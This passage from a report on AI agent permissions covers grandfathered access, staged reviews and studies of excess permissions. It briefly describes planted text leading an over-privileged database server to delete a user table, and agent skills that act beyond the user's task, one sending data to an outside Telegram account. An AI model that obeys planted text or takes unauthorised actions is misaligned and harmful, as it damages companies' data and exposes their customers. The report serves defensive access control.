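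Noyan also tested the rules on dangerous pairs of permissions without the predictions, as if an attacker had bypassed the predictions. The rules reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, which the rules had removed because the department's limits also included the other. Noyan therefore recommends applying the rules while the agent works, so that using one permission blocks the other, but hasn't tested this.

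The test included only honest tasks, but an attacker who can alter a task's description could get the system to grant too many permissions. The small model was also trained on the same six departments it was tested on, so it might do worse in a new one. Even so, the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is large enough to make the approach worth developing.

### A staged migration

The invented company can combine these methods, starting with the permissions that could do the most damage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter controls for tasks that can't be undone, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company, than for tasks that can, such as flagging a database entry or drafting an email.

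When a user switches Claude Code to automatic checking, it keeps narrow approvals, such as one for a tool that tidies code, but suspends those broad enough to run any program. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of broad approvals will always be incomplete. The suspended approvals return if the user switches back, which a company would need to prevent.

Suppose the 10,000 permissions fall into four groups:

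| Permissions | Number | What the company does | Work interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, irreversible actions, such as deleting live data or paying suppliers | 400 | Requires a person's approval for each use from day one, and reviews all 400 in the first week | Payments, deletions and outside emails wait for approval |
| Reading confidential data | 1,600 | Reviews them by the third week, and meanwhile blocks outside messages in any session that has read such data | Tasks that look up a customer's file and then write to the customer |
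| Changes that staff can undo | 3,000 | Accepts them for 90 days, then switches off unused ones on trial | A few rare tasks after day 90 |
| Reading ordinary data | 5,000 | Same as for changes that staff can undo | A few rare tasks after day 90 |

Before the first day, the company has to replace the tokens that agents could use to bypass the gateway. This may break some forgotten scripts, so it is best to replace the tokens one system at a time, with someone ready to help.

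The first 400 permissions take the reviewers 33 hours. Suppose the agents use 60 of them every week, need another 40 only in emergencies and don't need the remaining 300. Reviewers should remove any permission whose owner can't name a task that requires it. Someone must be available at any hour to approve requests to use the emergency permissions, such as overwriting a live database from a backup.

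Reviewing the 1,600 permissions to read confidential data takes another 133 hours. Until the reviewers finish, an agent can look up a customer's file and draft a reply, but a person has to send it. This will annoy the customer service team more than any other stage will, so the reviewers could start with that team's agents.

That leaves 8,000 permissions and about ten weeks. The reviewers need to examine only those that the agents use, roughly 2,300 on the earlier assumptions, which takes less than two and a half weeks. On day 90 the gateway switches off the other 5,700 as a trial. If the agents need 400 of the 8,000 about once a year, about 310 of those will not appear in the logs, and about 200 tasks will fail over the next year, or four a week. None of those failures blocks an emergency deletion or a backup, and someone can restore the access within minutes.

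The reviewers spend about four and a half weeks on all this, compared with ten and a half for reviewing every permission. If they judge correctly, only 100 of the 400 most dangerous permissions remain, and approving those again after a model upgrade takes about eight hours. The company could also run task-based predictions in the background, recording what they would have blocked but letting it through, and enforce them once wrongful denials are rare enough for its staff to handle.

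## How much unreviewed access is carried over

No published study seems to have measured grandfathered agent permissions directly. To do so, researchers would have to list every permission a group of agents held on the day a control took effect, record which ones someone had reviewed, and check the permissions again a year or two later. Existing studies mostly count excess permissions at one moment, whether or not a control had accepted them. They find many excess permissions, but their headline percentages measure different things and are easy to misread.

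### Unused, unneeded and dangerous permissions

A permission is unused if the logs show no use of it in some period. It is unneeded if the agent could do its job without it, and dangerous if its misuse could do serious harm. One company's agents might hold all of these:

| Permission | Used in the last 90 days | Needed | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a product list left over from a trial | No | No | No |
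| Restore the customer database from a backup | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edit customer records, for an agent that only has to read them but opens them in an editing tool | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pay suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An activity log shows only which permissions an AI system has used. Finding out which ones it needs takes a test or a well-informed owner, and deciding which ones are dangerous takes a judgement about consequences.

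An agent can also stop needing a permission partway through a task. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12 workflows and counted one unit for every unnecessary permission in force at each step. An agent with access to everything in its area averaged 117 units. About 91 came from permissions the task never needed, 13 from ones it would need later, and 13 from ones it no longer needed. Limiting the agent to the permissions for its task removed the 91 and left the other 26. The researchers designed the workflows, so real proportions will differ. But a reviewer who checks only whether a task needs a permission will miss the time it stays in force after its last use.

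### The 1% figure for cloud accounts

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that cloud identities, meaning logins for people or software, use 1% of their permissions. The report drew on more than 500 risk assessments covering Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft was selling a tool to reduce excess permissions at the time, and companies that suspected a problem may have been more likely to ask for an assessment.

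The 1% measures use, so the other 99% includes permissions that people need but rarely exercise. The figure is also low because more than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days, and more than half had access to everything. The three clouds offered about 40,000 kinds of permission, so an administrator with full access who used 400 of them would have used 1%. By the following year there were 51,000 kinds, so the same administrator doing the same work would have used 0.8%, although nobody had decided to grant anything.

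Microsoft's other editions give similar results. The *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*, which covers 209 million identities, found that identities used 2% of their permissions overall, and software identities, the group most like agents, used 3%. The share of inactive software identities fell from 80% to 40% in a year, but identities with access to everything still made up more than half of the total. Companies may have found it easier to remove abandoned logins than to restrict powerful ones.

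In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 open-source applications built for Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs on demand. They used software to work out from the code which permissions each application needed, rather than measuring which ones it used. The developers had granted 538,390 permissions and the code needed 1,896, so more than 99% were excess. All of the excess was in 376 of the applications, fewer than half.

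Most of the difference comes from wildcards, which are entries such as "every action in the storage service" that can each grant hundreds of permissions. The 184 applications that used wildcards held an average of 2,878 permissions each, and together they held 98% of the total. This is fairly good news for reviewers, because replacing a wildcard takes one decision, however many permissions it removes.

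Yeboah-Duako and Datta also found 93 applications with permissions that could help an attacker gain further privileges, but only 19 applications needed such permissions. Another 12 applications could interfere with security logging or alarms, and none of them needed to. To check the method, the researchers ran 31 functions with reduced permissions in a simulated Amazon environment. All but two behaved as before, and only one of those two failed because of the reduction. The applications weren't AI agents, and the study examined published code rather than live accounts.

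### GitHub's old default

The other widely quoted figure, that 99.8% of 447,238 GitHub workflows were over-privileged, comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022). A workflow is an automated job, such as testing code whenever it changes. GitHub gives each workflow a token, which at the time could read and change the repository unless someone restricted the token. Only about 900 of the workflows studied contained a setting for the token's permissions, and the researchers counted all the others as over-privileged.

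The researchers were therefore counting workflows whose developers had left the default alone. Some workflows do need to change the repository, for example to publish a new version, and the sample favoured them because the researchers looked for repositories that workflows had modified. The count could also include workflows that were already restricted. GitHub (2021) announced in April that administrators could make read-only access the default for a whole organisation or repository, and a workflow's own file wouldn't show this setting. Pull requests from public forks, which are changes outsiders propose from their own copies, got a read-only token in any case.

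In February 2023, GitHub called the old default "too permissive" and made read-only access the default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts (GitHub, 2023). It grandfathered the permissions of existing organisations and repositories by leaving their settings unchanged. A later study shows what happened to those permissions.

Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* compared the same 18,938 workflows, all from projects created before 2023, in December 2022 and September 2024. The number that set no permissions of their own fell from 16,036 (84.7%) to 14,192 (74.9%), a decline of about 7% a year. At that rate, about half of them would still set no permissions after ten years.

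This is the closest thing to a measured survival rate for grandfathered permissions, but it isn't exact. Some of the 14,192 may not have had write access, because an administrator may have restricted the default without changing the workflow files. The comparison also leaves out workflows whose access ended because developers deleted them. On the other hand, Huang and Lin chose popular, active projects, whose developers probably pay more attention to security than most.

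### Agents, their tools and their owners

For MCP servers, the best recent count comes from *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which examined 254 public servers that connect agents to databases. It sorted database access into three levels (reading data, changing data and administering the database) and compared the level each server's setup material requested with the level its code used. The setup material requested a higher level in 207 cases (81.5%). Of the 47 servers that explicitly requested full control, 31 only read and added data. One recommended a superuser account to read three tables.

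An administrator can ignore the instructions and supply a narrower login, so 81.5% isn't the share of live servers with excess access. The comparison also misses excess access within a level. For example, it wouldn't flag a server that reads one table through a login that can read every table.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what agent skills do rather than what they can access. It confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%) took actions the user's task didn't authorise or require. One skill, meant to chart a user's work sessions, also included instructions to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history for sending. A skill could pass all these tests and still hold a password that opens every database in the company, so the 9.6% is weak evidence of how common excess permissions are.

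Nobody seems to have published a similar count of old OAuth grants that now cover an agent.

Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems reach data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. And 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Zorz quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells breach-containment products and may well have sponsored the survey.

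The 70% figure is the share of organisations that have removed at least some approvals, and a company with one agent counts as much as a company with a thousand. It does not measure how many permissions the agents hold or whether anyone reviewed them. The 62% figure is more relevant because those organisations have to retrofit their safeguards.

Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) lists where agents have write access: collaboration tools (53%), email (40%), code repositories (25%) and identity management systems (8%). These permissions can be dangerous, but some agents need them. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*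 reports that Aembit, which sells access controls for software, commissioned that survey. If the result is roughly right, many companies couldn't yet tell which permissions their agents use.

### An estimate for the invented company

Without direct measurements, the best available method is to state some assumptions and calculate. Let N be the number of permissions and e the share that are excess. The company reviews a share c of them, and a review has a chance d of removing an excess permission. Excess permissions also disappear for other reasons, for instance because the company shuts an agent down, at a yearly rate a. The number of excess permissions left after t years is:

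N · e · (1 − c·d) · exp(−a·t)

The company starts with N·e excess permissions. The review removes a share c·d of them, leaving N·e·(1 − c·d), and attrition then steadily reduces that number.

The hypothetical company has 10,000 permissions, of which 70% are excess. Suppose it reviews half of them, reviewers remove 20% of the excess permissions they see, and attrition is 10% a year. The review reduces the 7,000 excess permissions to 6,300, and about 5,200 remain after two years. All these inputs are assumptions, so the table shows the effect of changing each one separately.

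| Change to the assumptions | Excess permissions left |
|---|---|
| None | 5,200 of 7,000 |
| 60% of permissions are excess, not 70% | 4,400 of 6,000 |
| No review at all | 5,700 of 7,000 |
| Reviewers remove 5% of the excess they see | 5,600 of 7,000 |
| Reviewers remove 80% of the excess they see | 3,400 of 7,000 |
| The company reviews everything | 4,600 of 7,000 |
| Attrition is 7% a year, as in the GitHub workflows | 5,500 of 7,000 |
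| Attrition is 30% a year | 3,500 of 7,000 |
| Five years pass instead of two | 3,800 of 7,000 |

Under the original assumptions, 74% of the excess permissions remain, whatever the values of N and e. A company can therefore estimate what share of its excess will remain without knowing how much it has. The review makes little difference, since skipping it leaves only about 570 more excess permissions after two years. The 5% row may be more realistic than the 20% row, because reviewers rarely revoke anything in practice.

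Attrition probably slows as well, because permissions that are easy to remove tend to go first, and those that remain may belong to logins that everyone is afraid to change. The formula also optimistically assumes that the company adds no new excess permissions.

### Weighting permissions by possible damage

Counting permissions gives equal weight to reading a product list and deleting the customer database. Suppose instead that the most dangerous 5% of the company's permissions could each do ten times as much damage as any other, and that 70% of both these permissions and the rest are excess. The company could spend five minutes reviewing every permission and remove 20% of the excess, or spend 20 minutes on each of the 500 most dangerous and remove 80% of the excess among them.

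| | Light review of all 10,000 | Careful review of the riskiest 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | 833 hours | 167 hours |
| Excess permissions removed | 1,400 | 280 |
| Share of possible damage removed | 20% | 28% |

The careful review removes a fifth as many permissions but more of the possible damage, in a fifth of the time. In general, if s is the share of possible damage that lies in the riskiest group and D is the chance that a careful review removes an excess permission there, the careful review does better when:

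s · D > d

With D at 80% and d at 20%, the riskiest group has to account for more than a quarter of the possible damage. Here it does when a dangerous permission is at least 6.4 times as damaging as an ordinary one. If the light review removes only 5% of the excess, 1.3 times as damaging is enough.

The company has to pick the right 500, though. If only half of its choices are among the most dangerous, the careful review removes 15% of the possible damage, which is less than the light review removes. Broad risk labels won't help much. Microsoft classed more than half of all cloud permission types as high-risk in 2023, which is too many to review first. Narrower tests, such as whether staff could undo the action a permission allows, leave a shorter list.

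### What changes when a company records access as approved

A control that accepts existing access usually records it in a baseline as approved. This gives agents no new access, but it makes the company less likely to notice or question the access they already have.

A gateway that compares each request with the approved list does not flag the use of a permission on that list. Ma and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem with a server that only needed to read data for reports but had a login with administrative rights. Planted text led it to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command and logged it as an administrative operation by an authenticated account, an accurate entry that contained no sign of a problem.

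Audits also become less informative. An auditor who compares today's permissions with the baseline is comparing the system with its own past, just as pinning a tool late means checking it against whatever it had already become. The invented company could pass such an audit with all 7,000 excess permissions in place. If someone removed one, the audit would report the removal as a deviation, and software that corrects deviations automatically might restore the permission.

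The access can then spread to new agents. After the review in the estimate, each of the company's 200 agents still has about 31 excess permissions. If a team creates 25 new agents by copying old ones, it adds nearly 800 excess permissions, more than the 700 the review removed. GitHub's 2023 change allows something similar. New repositories inherit their organisation's default, so one created today in an organisation that kept the old setting still starts with write access.

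NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, describes a baseline configuration as a specification that people have formally reviewed and agreed on. Organisations following the catalogue must review and update that baseline. Under a separate control, they must also check, at regular intervals they set themselves, whether assigned privileges are still needed, and remove or reassign them where necessary. A company that imports its existing access and never examines it has done neither review, even if it calls the imported file a baseline.

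### Labelling what nobody has reviewed

A recorded but unreviewed list of permissions is still better than no list. With a list, the company can detect new access, see what a stolen token could do, and decide what to review first. PocketOS could have noticed the risk from its token with such a list. The list causes trouble only when people take it as evidence that somebody reviewed the access.

Marking imported entries helps prevent that, and the mark is more useful with an owner and an end date. An entry in the invented company's baseline might look like this:

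| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permission | Delete customer records |
| Held by | Sales-reporting agent |
| Status | Inherited, not reviewed |
| Owner | Head of sales operations |
| Recorded on | 1 March |
| Ends unless renewed | 30 May |

The status should change only when the owner names a task that needs the permission. Frequent use isn't enough. Parkinson and colleagues treat repeated use as evidence that the agent needs the access for its work, but not that permanent access is safe. Their design includes a policy that can forbid an agent permanent access even when short-term access is acceptable.

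The control should also act on the label that marks a permission as unreviewed. It can let an agent use an unreviewed permission but raise an alarm if the permission is dangerous. It can also block the copying of unreviewed permissions to a new agent, so that the new agent's owner has to request them. An auditor can then report how many permissions are still unreviewed and how many have changed.

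Labelling permissions won't get them reviewed. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive quoted by Zorz, says organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." An end date makes postponement harder. A named owner does too, because a warning sent to a shared inbox may not reach anyone who can make the decision.

A company that keeps these labels can also replace the estimate's assumptions with its own figures. If it counts each month how many inherited entries its reviewers examine, how many they remove and how many disappear for other reasons, it will know its review share, removal rate and attrition rate within a year. To estimate how much excess its reviewers miss, it would need to check a sample again, more carefully.
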